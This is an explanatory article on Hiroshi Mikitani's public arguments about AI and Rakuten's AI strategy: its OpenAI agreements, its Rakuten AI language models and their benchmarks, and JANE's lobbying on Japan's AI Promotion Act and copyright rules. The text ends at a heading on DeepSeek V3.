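# Hiroshi Mikitani's public views on AI and Rakuten's AI strategy

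## Mikitani's two roles and the start of Rakuten's AI programme, 2023 to early 2025

Hiroshi Mikitani, known in English as Mickey, is the founder, chairman and chief executive of Rakuten Group, a Japanese company with businesses ranging from online shopping and travel booking to banking, insurance and mobile telephony. He also heads a business lobby, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE). Since 2023 he has argued in both roles that Japanese companies and the Japanese government must adopt artificial intelligence quickly, and that the government should regulate it lightly. Over the same period Rakuten has both bought and sold AI. It has signed agreements with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, spread AI tools through its offices and shops, and released several language models.

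### Rakuten, JANE and Keidanren

Mikitani founded Rakuten in February 1997, according to the company's official record of his career, *Hiroshi Mikitani*. It began as an online shopping mall, Rakuten Ichiba, where merchants pay a monthly fee to keep a shop. By 2023 it had more than 70 services and annual revenue of 2.1 trillion yen. Rakuten's *Record high revenue and Group-level profitability* (2024) lists revenue of 1.21 trillion yen for the internet businesses, 725.2 billion for finance and 364.6 billion for mobile, before subtracting trade between divisions. A loyalty scheme, Rakuten Points, ties the services together. The mobile business, which opened its network fully in 2020, has been the expensive part. Mikitani puts its 2023 operating loss at 337.5 billion yen in Rakuten's *Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024).

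JANE is a lobby group made up mainly of internet and technology companies, though its executive officers include people from a railway group, the confectioner Lotte and Cisco's Japanese arm. JANE (2026) counted 506 member companies at the end of February 2026. More than half of its roughly 50 board members and executives are company founders. Its basic principle is "Give more authority to the private sector", and much of its work consists of sending the government tax proposals, comments on draft guidelines and statements on new cabinets.

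Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is the older and larger body, dating from August 1946. In April 2026 its members included 1,580 companies and 103 national industry associations, and it says its task is to establish consensus in the business community. Rakuten used to be a member. In May 2011, two months after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Mikitani announced on Twitter that he was thinking of leaving. The Diplomat's *Rakuten to Jump Keidanren Ship* (2011) traces the quarrel to electricity policy, where Keidanren wanted to keep the existing regional monopolies. By July his complaint was broader, and in The Japan Times' *Rakuten chief defends exit from Keidanren* (2011) he accuses the federation of protecting "Galapagos", the Japanese shorthand for industries that evolve in isolation to suit the home market.

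When Mikitani left Keidanren, he was already running the Japan e-Business Association, which started in February 2010. The association became JANE in June 2012, when it widened its focus from internet business to industry in general.

Mikitani has led the association ever since, while Keidanren has had four new chairmen. Rakuten also supports JANE, as the company acknowledges in *JANE celebrates 10 years of transforming Japan* (Rakuten, 2022). His two roles overlap most visibly at the Digital Society Initiative Conference, an advisory council of Japan's Digital Agency on which he sits. He gave the council his opinion on the government's digital plan in *「デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画」の改定に当たっての意見* (Mikitani, 2024), under a heading that lists Rakuten Group and JANE, followed by his own name. *AI の導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見* (Mikitani, 2026), a paper on strengthening the use of AI, has the same heading. In the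 2024 paper, he asks the government to drop a planned ban on some online sales of medicines, a request that both an internet lobby and the owner of an online mall would naturally make.

Still, JANE represents other companies besides Rakuten. Its vice representative director, Susumu Fujita, chairs CyberAgent, which builds Japanese language models that compete with Rakuten's. JANE's comments to ministries have to be acceptable to such members too, so they are weaker evidence of Mikitani's own opinion than his speeches are.

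### The agreements with OpenAI

ChatGPT runs on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, summarise and answer questions. Rakuten was using OpenAI's models before the two companies announced any partnership. By the summer of 2023, its messaging app Viber had a ChatGPT chatbot, its brokerage was trying out an assistant that explained the basics of investing, and its life insurer had put ChatGPT on agents' terminals. Rakuten (2023) listed these services in its account of an August event in Yokohama, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Mikitani on stage by video.

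Rakuten (2023) announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 2 August, the day the event opened. Reuters also reported the agreement in *Rakuten signs MoU with OpenAI to develop services* (2023). Such a memorandum usually records intentions and commits the parties to little. OpenAI's most definite promise was priority access to its API, the interface through which another company's software calls its models, along with support in using it. Rakuten would build AI into its products and use plugins, a kind of add-on, to bring its services into ChatGPT. The companies would also "explore" uses and commercial opportunities.

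On 14 November Rakuten (2023) named OpenAI as a strategic partner and this time announced a product, Rakuten AI for Business, which Rakuten would offer using OpenAI's technology. Rakuten described an "analyst" that answers questions about a company's data with charts, an "agent" that helps customer-service staff as they work, and a "librarian" that answers questions from a client's documents. Only invited customers could use it at first, and Rakuten planned to offer it more widely in 2024 and beyond. Rakuten's later accounts of when the platform launched are hard to reconcile. In its report on the 2024 Yokohama event, Rakuten said the platform had connected companies of all sizes with AI tools since 2023, but early in 2025 it wrote of the platform's "recent launch".

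Rakuten and OpenAI announced their telecoms agreement on 26 February 2024, the opening day of the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona (Rakuten, 2024). They said they would develop tools for companies that plan, build and run mobile networks. The tools would handle customer service, tune the network and predict which equipment needed maintenance. Rakuten agreed to supply realistic industry scenarios and to offer its own network, Rakuten Mobile, for testing. The announcement was almost entirely about future work.

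None of these announcements gave a price, a duration or a minimum volume of business, and neither company promised to work only with the other. Rakuten had a close relationship with its supplier but was free to use other suppliers. In his 2024 keynote, as Rakuten reported it, Mikitani spoke of taking models from OpenAI "and other industry leaders" while also building some in-house.

### AI-nization and Triple 20

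In 2010 Mikitani began making English the working language of Rakuten, a project he called Englishnization. Rakuten uses a similar name, "AI-nization", for putting AI into every part of its business, and Mikitani gave figures for this effort in early 2024.

In his New Year message, *Generative AI, new milestones and future growth*, Mikitani (2024) introduced a "new 'Triple 20' project" to raise productivity by 20% in marketing, in operations and among Rakuten's clients. These clients are businesses, chiefly the merchants and hotels that sell through Rakuten's sites, and in November 2023 he had put their number at 900,000. In February he told investors that Triple 20 was a goal for the "midterm", and Rakuten's *Integrated Report 2023* places it under the heading "Vision 2030".

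The targets were less concrete than Mikitani claimed at the 2024 keynote, where he insisted they were "concrete targets" and more than a vague suggestion to use AI. In the New Year message, the investor presentation and the keynote, he gave the percentages without a starting figure or a formula, and he used both "efficiency" and "productivity". If marketing efficiency means sales per yen of advertising, a 20% rise in sales on the same budget raises efficiency by 20%, but a 20% budget cut with steady sales raises it by 25%, because the company gets the same sales from four-fifths of the money. Rakuten could report either result as "20%". The target for clients is even harder to check, since Rakuten can see what a merchant sells on its mall but has no obvious way of seeing how many hours the merchant's staff work.

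Rakuten did publish results for particular tools. The most informative are for semantic search, which matches the meaning of a query instead of its exact words, so that a shopper can ask for a jacket for a chilly picnic. In *We must embrace AI, but we also need to stay human*, Mikitani (2024) reported that semantic search had raised the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a purchase, by as much as 2.7 percentage points in trials. At the merchants' conference in January 2025, he said that the new search had cut the number of queries with no results by nearly 98.5% and raised the value of sales by 5.3%. The effects are plausible for a search engine that used to return an empty page when the words didn't match, but he did not describe the comparison behind them. Nor can one tool's effect on sales be added to another's to reach 20%.

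He also said at the conference that some 30,000 Rakuten employees were using the company's internal AI platform, 8,000 of them every day, and that more than 30,000 of about 50,000 merchants were using a trial version of an assistant that writes product descriptions and helps to answer customers. Adoption was quick, but these figures count users, and Triple 20 was supposed to be about output. Rakuten later reported AI's contribution as profit in yen, giving a figure of 25.5 billion yen for 2025 in *Record-high Group revenue and full year profitability in Mobile* (2026). This measure is easier to compare from year to year but cannot be converted back into the original percentages.

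### The argument from data

In nearly every speech of the period, Mikitani argued that Rakuten could expect to do well out of AI because of its data. An AI system needs a lot of data, and Rakuten has records of what about 100 million members in Japan buy, where they travel, how they bank and invest and how they use their phones, all linked by a single membership. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that Silicon Valley companies may have data on searches and behaviour, but he doubted that they could offer skis to a customer with a Hokkaido holiday ahead, or furniture to a new mortgage holder. He had made the same point to engineers in November 2023. In Rakuten's *CEO Mikitani*, he says of the American companies, "They have behavioral data but they do not have transactional data."

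The claim is partly right. A home loan predicts furniture shopping better than a search for sofas does, and few companies have data on both the loan and the sofa purchase. But the claim is too broad if it covers all large technology companies, since Amazon, which competes with Rakuten in Japan, knows what its customers buy. Rakuten's range of services is not unique in Japan either, as SoftBank's group also has a mobile network, an online shopping business and a payments app. Rakuten's integrated report words the claim more carefully, saying that "few" global platforms hold both search and purchase data.

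Mikitani also says OpenAI wanted to work with Rakuten because of its data, but there is little evidence for this. Rakuten did not commit to giving OpenAI customer data in any of the three announcements, and in November 2023 it promised business users that their confidential data would stay secure from end to end. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, talked at the time about bringing AI to online experiences in Japan. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to want a customer with 900,000 business clients, and Mikitani himself mentioned those clients as a second attraction.

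By January 2025 he was using the data argument to defend the mobile network, which many observers thought was a mistake after four years of losses. In a Bloomberg interview that The Japan Times carried, he replied that the network and its more than eight million users helped train Rakuten's AI, and called the exclusive data "extremely powerful". He also said, "We have no intent to compete against OpenAI or Google." Rakuten would instead build "a more vertically integrated, specialized AI", meaning one for its own lines of business.

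The best figure Rakuten has published in support of the network is that people who took out a mobile contract went on to buy 60% more on Rakuten Ichiba than before. According to a footnote in the integrated report, Rakuten took customers who joined between April 2020 and January 2023 and compared their purchases in the 12 months before joining with their purchases in 2023. It used no comparison group of similar customers who stayed with another network. Some of the new subscribers would have spent more anyway, and Rakuten gives subscribers extra points for shopping at the mall, which gives them a reason to move purchases there that is unrelated to AI. Rakuten itself warns that the recovery from the pandemic contributed to another figure, a rough doubling of travel bookings. The 60% figure suggests that a phone contract makes customers more loyal shoppers, but it isn't evidence that phone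 data make for a better model, which was the claim in the interview.

The network's finances have improved since then. Rakuten (2026) reported that Rakuten Mobile had 10.01 million subscriptions and an operating loss of 166.0 billion yen in 2025, but made its first full-year profit on EBITDA, which excludes interest, tax and the writing down of equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, the whole group made its first net profit since the second quarter of 2020 (Rakuten, 2026). These results weaken the case that the network was a blunder. However, more subscribers and higher revenue per subscriber could account for much of the improvement, and would have helped with or without AI.

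### The first models

In March 2024 Rakuten took a modest first step towards the specialised AI that Mikitani had in mind by releasing Rakuten AI 7B, a set of language models with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). Rakuten built them by taking Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI that works best in English, and training it further on about 175 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Japanese and English text.

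Building on an existing base model is common and sensible. A base model, also called a foundation model, has already been trained at great cost on general text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as instructions paired with good answers. Rakuten published its own foundation model and two fine-tuned versions, one for following instructions and one for conversation. All three are open-weight models, so anyone can download the parameters, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and adaptation. Rakuten could use Mistral-7B because it was open in the same way. Ting Cai, Rakuten's AI chief, was frank about this. Rakuten reported that his team had been working with a different base model, saw that Mistral's was better and switched to it, keeping the same data and training method. Rakuten's openness in 2024 is relevant to the dispute that followed the release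 of Rakuten AI 3.0 by Rakuten (2026).

*RakutenAI-7B* (2024), the technical paper on the models, describes an extension of Mistral's vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 entries so that Japanese text would be split into fewer tokens. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from this fixed list, and the model does a round of computation for each one. Mistral's original list covered Japanese poorly. When a character is missing from the list, the tokenizer uses the bytes in which a computer stores it, normally three per Japanese character. The word 楽天 ("Rakuten") therefore takes six tokens if neither character is on the list, two if both are, and one if the whole word has its own entry.

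Users of commercial models commonly pay by the token, so using fewer tokens directly lowers their bill. Cai gave the example of a sentence that falls from five tokens to three, which makes it 40% cheaper to process. At that ratio, about two-thirds more Japanese text also fits into the limited amount a model can consider at once. The 16,000 new vocabulary entries add about 130 million parameters, less than 2% of the total, because each entry needs 4,096 numbers where text enters the model and another 4,096 where it leaves.

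The foundation model averaged 69.8 points on a standard set of Japanese tests and the instruction model averaged 77.3, the best results at the time among open Japanese models in their categories. When Rakuten released the models, it said they were "developed for research purposes" and that it would keep considering other options for its services. Mikitani was more enthusiastic in January 2025, when he told merchants that Rakuten could tune the model towards shopping "because we developed it ourselves". But Rakuten had built the model on one that somebody else had already put through the first and most expensive stage of training, which shows that a company can specialise a model it did not develop from scratch.

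Rakuten AI 2.0 followed in February 2025. Rakuten made it by expanding the 7B model into a mixture of experts (Rakuten, 2025). In this design, parts of the network exist in several parallel versions, called experts, and a small component called a router selects which of them process each token. Rakuten AI 2.0 has eight experts and uses two for each token. It has 47 billion parameters in total, rather than the 56 billion a reader might infer from the name "8x7B", because the experts share the rest of the network. About 13 billion are active for each token.

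The size of each part can be worked out from those two totals. Going from two experts to eight adds 34 billion parameters, so each expert has about 5.7 billion, which leaves about 1.7 billion for the shared part. One expert plus the shared part comes to 7.4 billion, roughly the size of the original 7B model. Each token takes about as much computation as it would in a 13-billion-parameter model, while the whole system has far more room to store what it has learned. However, a computer running the model must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory.

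Rakuten tested the new model on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o marking the answers. The model scored 7.08, ahead of 6.96 for Tanuki-8x8B, another Japanese mixture-of-experts model, and 6.93 for a CyberAgent model. With so few questions and an AI marker, such small gaps mean little. Rakuten compared it only with models from other Japanese companies and universities, so the scores don't show how far it was behind the best American or Chinese systems of early 2025.

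Rakuten released Rakuten AI 2.0 mini alongside the larger model. The mini model has 1.5 billion parameters and is meant for phones and other small devices. It scored 4.91 on the same test, slightly above a Japanese rival with 1.8 billion parameters and slightly below one with 3.7 billion. Rakuten trained it from scratch on English and Japanese text. The larger model was built from Rakuten AI 7B, which was itself based on a Mistral model, although Rakuten named only its own 7B model as the starting point in the February 2025 announcement.

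## The case for fast adoption and light regulation, 2024 to 2026

While Rakuten was building its first models, the Japanese government was working out rules for companies that develop or use AI. Mikitani's first proposal, in an April 2024 paper for the Digital Society Initiative Conference, was to cut income, corporate and inheritance tax drastically so that skilled and wealthy people would move to Japan instead of Singapore or Hong Kong. He argued that AI was transforming the economy and that Japan's most important task was to attract talent, intellectual property and investment from abroad.

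Japan does tax the rich more heavily than Singapore and Hong Kong. Its top rates of income tax (including local tax) and inheritance tax are both about 55%, while the other two have no inheritance tax. But Mikitani did not estimate what the cuts would cost or how many AI engineers they would attract, and lower inheritance tax would also help rich families with no connection to AI. JANE's later proposals were narrower. In November 2025 it asked for a much larger tax credit for AI research and permission to write off more than the purchase price of AI software. Companies would get these benefits only by spending on AI, which makes them easier to defend as AI policy.

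JANE was cautious about regulation at first. In February 2024 it commented on the government's draft guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI, which were voluntary (soft law) rather than binding (hard law). JANE withheld its final opinion because the government was still considering legislation and certification. But it reported its members' worries that record-keeping might slow start-ups, and that some of the information companies were supposed to share, such as how they collect and label data, was the core of their products. JANE wanted expectations to vary with the type of model, the company's part in developing it and the possible harm to life or property. It also asked what a company would gain by following the guidelines, and suggested a certificate that companies could advertise.

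### JANE's comment on the planned AI law

A year later the government was planning a law, and JANE responded to the draft report behind it in *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2024). The cover is dated 23 January of Reiwa 6 (2024), but the year should be Reiwa 7 (2025), because the government did not publish the draft until December 2024.

JANE opposed penalties. It agreed that Japan had to deal with AI's risks, but thought the threat of punishment could discourage research, and preferred to make the law effective through "certain" duties and responsibilities. It also worried that, because Japanese companies tend to obey rules, a rule that overseas companies ignored would put only the Japanese ones at a disadvantage. Leaving out penalties does not solve this real problem, because a voluntary rule also burdens only the companies that follow it. A fine that applied to everyone selling in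 Japan would narrow the gap.

JANE also objected to a certification scheme designed only for Japan. It wrote that earlier schemes of this kind had raised costs and kept start-ups out, and it doubted that any organisation could assess such new technology properly. In the same comment, it asked the government to prepare quickly for international certification, for instance under ISO standards, and to make a certificate worth having. Its objection was to a certificate with no value abroad, so it did not reverse its 2024 suggestion.

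JANE wanted an exemption for credit scoring. The EU's AI Act treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but JANE argued that Japan's laws on instalment sales and money lending already covered the subject. Those laws make lenders check that a borrower can repay. The EU is concerned that an automated score may discriminate against people or shut them out of essential services, and a check on ability to repay doesn't address either problem. Rakuten has an interest in the exemption because it runs a bank and a credit card business.

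However, JANE did want some binding rules, with soft law as the basis and the "minimum necessary" hard law added to it. It accepted that the government needed powers to investigate companies to deal with bad actors, provided that the government set a clear threshold and kept inquiries from becoming excessive. It also asked the government to consider requiring AI services to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and cited the EU's rule as a precedent.

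### The AI Promotion Act of 2025

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act sets out principles, creates an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet first adopted that December. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which the misuse of AI has violated people's rights, and it can then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 essay from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the approach as permissive compared with the EU's detailed obligations.

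The Act is close to what JANE wanted. It has no fines or certification scheme, and because it doesn't sort AI into risk categories, it gives credit scoring no special treatment. Article 16 provides for inquiries, though in a mild form. The Act is lighter than JANE's position in one respect, since it has no duty to tell users about AI.

The draft report already proposed limiting binding rules to matters companies could not be expected to handle voluntarily, and JANE marked 17 of its 19 comments as agreement. The government and JANE may have held similar views from the start, so none of this is evidence that JANE shaped the law.

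### Later requests: old laws, new codes and liability

After the Act took effect, JANE commented on the plan and guidelines that would fill in the details. In November 2025 it complained that the outline of the Basic Plan lacked urgency, and suggested adding a warning that Japan had lost in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too. It also objected to having about a week to comment and asked for a month. JANE repeated that request in December, when it supported the draft guideline's voluntary approach but wanted lighter expectations for companies that only provide AI services and more tolerance of failure in early research. The complaint about time is fair, and other groups had even more reason to make it, since few artists or patients have policy staff who can answer a ministry within a week.

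The November comment also mentioned Article 72 of the 1949 Attorney Act, which forbids people who are not lawyers to handle legal matters for payment. In August 2025 the Ministry of Justice said that a service might break this rule merely by using generative AI to answer questions with summaries of articles on employment matters. In March 2026 JANE traced the ban to a 1933 law against unlicensed people who stirred up other people's disputes, and argued that nobody had software in mind. It wanted the ministry to withdraw or revise its guidance first, then create a special exemption, and eventually wanted a law stating that supplying software is not unlicensed legal practice.

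The strongest argument in this case is about unequal treatment. A general chatbot will answer a legal question or recommend an insurance policy, while a Japanese company that sells a specialised tool for the same purpose has to worry about breaking the law. The government could make the treatment equal by loosening the rules for specialised tools or by applying professional rules to general chatbots. JANE raised both options in January 2025, but by 2026 it was asking for the first. For AI tools that help with tax or company registration, it proposed that users take responsibility for accepting an answer, as long as the provider warns them that the answer may be wrong. This would be hard on small businesses with no expert to turn to, because they are the least able to spot a mistake, even though they have the most to gain from such tools.

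The government had not changed its position by the summer of 2026. In June JANE noted that an official guide to civil liability published in April still treated legal AI as an aid to lawyers and warned that legal analysis without a lawyer's judgement might be unlawful.

The March comment listed rules and practices that obstruct AI, but in one case JANE also asked for new obligations on private companies. A member company had developed, partly with public research money, an AI that predicts agitation and other symptoms in people with dementia and suggests care to prevent them. Care homes keep their records in billing software, and many makers of that software offer no connection to outside programs and limit the export of data. Staff therefore have to enter the same information twice, so the AI adds to their work when it should reduce it. JANE asked for a way for homes and residents to move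 their data, common data standards, and a rule that software makers could not refuse to connect to approved AI tools without good reason. The case for opening up the data is good, but the AI's reported accuracy of about 80% is weak evidence that it is useful. If residents had symptoms on one day in five, a program that always predicted a day without symptoms would also be right 80% of the time.

JANE's longest objections concerned copyright. In late 2025 the government drafted a voluntary code on intellectual property and transparency for generative AI, under which companies would either follow each principle or explain why they did not. The first principle was that companies should publish information about their models, training data and safeguards. The other two would let rights-holders preparing legal action, and users whose AI output resembled someone's work, ask whether particular web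 addresses were in the training data. In January 2026 JANE replied that this would expose trade secrets, help attackers and burden companies that only build services on other people's models and cannot know what went into them. It feared that investors would treat an explanation for not following a principle as bad faith, which would make the code compulsory in practice. It also cited the Diet's resolution attached to the AI Promotion Act, which warned against excessive burdens and disclosure.

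The point about service providers is convincing, because a company cannot disclose what its supplier keeps secret. JANE's answer to rights-holders is weaker. It argued that they gain little from details of a model's internal design, since they want to know whether somebody used their work for training. But it also insisted that companies be free to refuse to answer that question when a rights-holder asks about a web address. JANE would leave the matter to the courts, which can order a party to produce documents and keep secrets confidential, so a rights-holder would have to sue to find out whether a company had used their work.

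By June 2026 the government was revising the Basic Plan. The new draft proposed using Article 16 more quickly and keeping the AI Promotion Act itself under review as more powerful AI brought more serious risks. JANE wanted self-regulation to remain the rule and asked for reduced liability for companies that follow the guidelines, arguing that they would otherwise have no incentive to comply. The argument has some merit, but the guideline deliberately sets no absolute standard of proper conduct, so it would often be unclear whether a company had earned the protection. Reduced liability would also leave people harmed by AI systems to bear more of the loss.

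### Where Mikitani wants firmer rules

In his own paper for the Digital Society Initiative Conference in December 2025, Mikitani also asked for support for sovereign AI, meaning AI that Japan can run without depending on foreign companies. He wrote that Japan should design its institutions on the assumption that AI agents make decisions autonomously. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding and buying a product, with little supervision. His proposal about agents is sensible because many laws assume that a person reads a notice or agrees to a contract. But he did not say who should be responsible when an agent decides badly, and six months later JANE was still asking the government to clarify this.

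He also asked for firm enforcement of the smartphone competition law, which came fully into force that month and is aimed at Apple and Google. He wanted app makers to be able to take payments on outside websites without paying high fees to those companies, and outside messaging and calling apps to work as conveniently as the built-in ones. Rakuten owns such an app, Viber. In 2024 he had opposed abolishing the law that places special obligations on NTT, the former telephone monopoly and a rival of Rakuten Mobile.

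Mikitani and JANE tend to favour rules that force established companies to open their systems and oppose rules that give AI developers new duties, so he is not against regulation in general. This view could be principled, since monopolies can block new products just as ministries can. It also suits Rakuten, which is smaller than Apple, Google and NTT and develops AI itself.

### The Project Syndicate essay

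Mikitani (2026) makes his fullest public case in *Japan's AI optimism translates into AI-friendly policies*, an opinion essay for Project Syndicate. He argues that Japanese people are unusually optimistic about AI, mainly because they have long worked with machines, and adds that an ageing country short of workers needs the help. In his view, companies such as Rakuten can provide it with Japanese-language models and mobile networks that repair their own faults, but only if regulation allows them to experiment. He says Japan's regulation does, because the AI Promotion Act has no stringent penalties and copyright law lets developers train on other people's works. He presents the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary international guidelines begun under Japan's G7 presidency, as proof that a country can take safety seriously without threatening fines. He also writes that Japan does not use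 AI enough and lacks the electricity and data centres to produce leading AI companies of its own.

His evidence for the optimism is a survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which a quarter of Japanese people felt anxious about AI, the lowest share in 32 countries. The figure probably comes from Ipsos (2024), which covered that many countries. A newer edition, Ipsos (2025), was already out when he wrote. It covered 30 countries, with about 2,000 respondents in Japan.

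| Share who agree, 2025 | Japan | United States | 30-country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous | 29% | 64% | 53% |
| AI products make me excited | 46% | 38% | 52% |
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 41% | 66% | 67% |
| AI will improve my country's economy | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| I trust my government to regulate AI responsibly | 32% | 31% | 54% |

Japan was still the least nervous country, and its people were more excited than Americans. But Ipsos calls Japan "neither excited nor nervous", and people there were the least likely of all to say that they understood AI, so many may be calm because they have not thought about it much. Ipsos also found that a country's median age did not explain most of the differences in attitudes, which weakens the idea that an ageing society welcomes AI because it is ageing. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation also used the 2024 Ipsos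 data and found Japanese opinion "strikingly pessimistic", because few people expected AI to improve their lives. The low anxiety and low expectations could both reflect indifference.

Mikitani's other figure is that only about one in ten Japanese people think AI will make the future worse, but the share depends on the topic. In 2025, 9% expected AI to make their health worse, while 21% expected it to make the economy worse and 24% the job market.

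Mikitani writes that Japanese courts interpret the law to allow training on copyrighted works, but the permission comes from Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, which the Diet added in 2018. The article lets people use a work without consent if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, and it names data analysis as an example. It does not apply when the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. When Mikitani wrote, the courts had not yet settled how far the article covers generative AI. The Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers had sued the American AI search company Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025. Those cases are mainly about copying articles to answer users' questions, so a win for the newspapers might not affect training, but they are the kind of legal battle that he says holds other countries back.

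He also says this access to data drew OpenAI into partnerships with companies like his, though he had earlier credited Rakuten's own customer data. Both could have played a part, but Article 30-4 applies to anyone who does the copying in Japan, so an American developer doesn't need a Japanese partner to use it.

The adoption figures are the biggest problem for Mikitani's argument. By his account, only half of Japanese companies use generative AI, compared with more than 90% in the United States, China and Germany. German companies work under the EU rules he criticises, so by his own figures, adoption is far higher in a strictly regulated country than in Japan. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when he wrote, so Germany is not a full test of that law. But the EU's strict data protection rules had applied since 2018, and they evidently had not stopped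 German companies from adopting generative AI.

The 90% figure for Germany is doubtful. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that only about a fifth of German businesses with ten or more workers used AI in 2024. Surveys that ask managers whether anyone in the company uses generative AI, or that reach mostly large firms, will give much higher numbers. Japan's lag is better supported. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites an OECD survey in which about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, against 30% to 55% in the other countries with comparable data. Light regulation may still help companies that develop models, but it has not been enough to get other companies to use them.

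JANE had offered a better explanation a year earlier, in its comment on the planned law. It said that many Japanese companies were uneasy about AI's unreliable quality, and that improving safety to remove these worries was urgent. If that is right, some rules could speed up adoption by giving buyers a reason to trust AI.

### Objections from rights-holders and the public

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports that Japanese artists and other creators in particular worry about infringement, because the law lets AI companies train on copyrighted works. It cites news reports from 2024 in which voice actors expressed frustration and Japanese media called for legal reform, saying that AI search infringes copyright. It also notes that when OpenAI launched its video generator Sora, users could for a time make videos with Japanese characters but not American ones. Defenders of the present law can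 reply that Article 30-4 covers only the use of works as data. An AI video that copies a protected character can still infringe copyright, even if the developer trained the model lawfully. But this reply works only if creators can find out what happened to their work, and JANE opposed the parts of the transparency code that would have let them do so.

Consumers have other worries. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, only 31% of Japanese respondents trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. 66% thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. Another concern, raised in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's essay, is sexual deepfakes, which China, South Korea and Singapore punish severely.

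JANE generally answers that existing law already covers serious violations of people's rights. That may be true of fraud or defamation, but JANE itself considers the old laws on lawyers, tax advisers and insurance agents unfit for AI. Existing law can be too weak in one field and too strict in another, so JANE's general claim has to be tested field by field. A specific law against deepfakes would fit within the "minimum necessary" hard law that JANE accepted in 2025.

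Opinion polls give the critics some support. In an April 2023 Kyodo News poll, nearly 70% of respondents in Japan wanted AI development to be regulated. Supporters of the government's approach can fairly point out that the poll came two years before the AI Promotion Act, and that people who want regulation don't necessarily want fines. Ipsos found low trust in government regulation, but this is also ambiguous, since some respondents may expect the government to do too little and others may expect it to interfere badly. Still, Ipsos noted that people in many of the countries most excited about AI also trust their governments to regulate it. This doesn't prove that trusted regulation makes people enthusiastic about AI, but it gives Mikitani little reason to assume that regulation would destroy their enthusiasm.

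## Rakuten AI 3.0, DeepSeek and the argument over domestic AI, July 2025 to 2026

Besides light regulation, Mikitani wants public support for Japanese AI, and Rakuten has received some. In July 2025 Rakuten won a place in the third round of the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, or GENIAC (Rakuten, 2025). The economy ministry and NEDO, a government funding agency, have run GENIAC since February 2024. It mainly helps developers pay for the computing power to train models. Rakuten used this help to produce Rakuten AI 3.0, which led to a dispute because it appears to be adapted from a Chinese model that Rakuten did not name.

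### What Rakuten proposed and what it built

Rakuten planned to start work in August 2025 on an open-weight model that could use a much larger memory to recall a user's earlier conversations and make suggestions based on them. In the same announcement, Rakuten said it focused on "smaller, highly efficient models".

The model Rakuten (2025) unveiled on 18 December is about 14 times as large as Rakuten AI 2.0. It has 671 billion parameters, according to its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Rakuten (2026) rounded this up to "approximately 700 billion" in the description. Like its predecessor, it is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through eight selected experts and one shared expert, so only 37 billion parameters, or 5.5% of the total, are active at a time, compared with about 28% in Rakuten AI 2.0. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 671 gigabytes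 of memory, and Rakuten's instructions divide it among eight graphics processors.

Rakuten did not mention the memory technique, the most original part of the July proposal, in its December announcement or in March 2026, when it released the model to the public. It may have continued that research separately. It did publish the parameters, as promised.

Rakuten put more emphasis on cost. Bloomberg's *Rakuten AI Boss Diverges From Big Tech in Prioritizing Low Cost* (2025) reported that low cost was the priority of Rakuten's AI chief, Ting Cai. Rakuten said that in trials on its own services, the model cost up to 90% less per token than other companies' "frontier" models. Such savings are plausible, since a company that runs a model on its own machines pays no profit margin to a supplier. But "up to" describes the best case, and Rakuten did not name the models it used for comparison or say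 whether its figure included the cost of training. Commercial prices vary so much that the choice of comparison model could account for a large part of the 90%.

### The test results

In December Rakuten again used the 80 questions of Japanese MT-Bench, with GPT-4o grading the answers. Rakuten AI 3.0 scored 8.88 and GPT-4o scored 8.67. AI graders often prefer their own writing, so using GPT-4o probably didn't help Rakuten, but a lead of 0.21 points is still too small to mean much. Rakuten AI 2.0's score fell by 0.29 points, from 7.08 in February to 6.79, because Rakuten had switched to a different version of the grader.

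GPT-4o was also out of date, as OpenAI had since released GPT-5. Swallow LLM, a Japanese project that ranks language models, added GPT-5 to its leaderboard in August 2025. Rakuten's lead over other Japanese developers was more convincing, because their best model scored 8.04. That model, from the Tokyo company ABEJA, has 32 billion parameters.

For the open release, Rakuten (2026) used four other tests, which cover knowledge of Japanese culture and history (JamC-QA), graduate-level reasoning (MMLU-ProX), competition mathematics (MATH-100) and following instructions (M-IFEval). A program can check the answers, so the scores don't depend on an AI marker's judgement. The day after the release, Rakuten corrected the scores of two rivals on the reasoning and mathematics tests.

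Those rivals had 120 billion and 32 billion parameters. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, calls the comparison unfair because Rakuten's model is so much larger. That objection is stronger for the 120-billion model, a mixture of experts with only about five billion active parameters, than for the 32-billion model. The smaller model uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs nearly as much computation per token as Rakuten's model, which has 37 billion active parameters.

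### How developers identified DeepSeek V3

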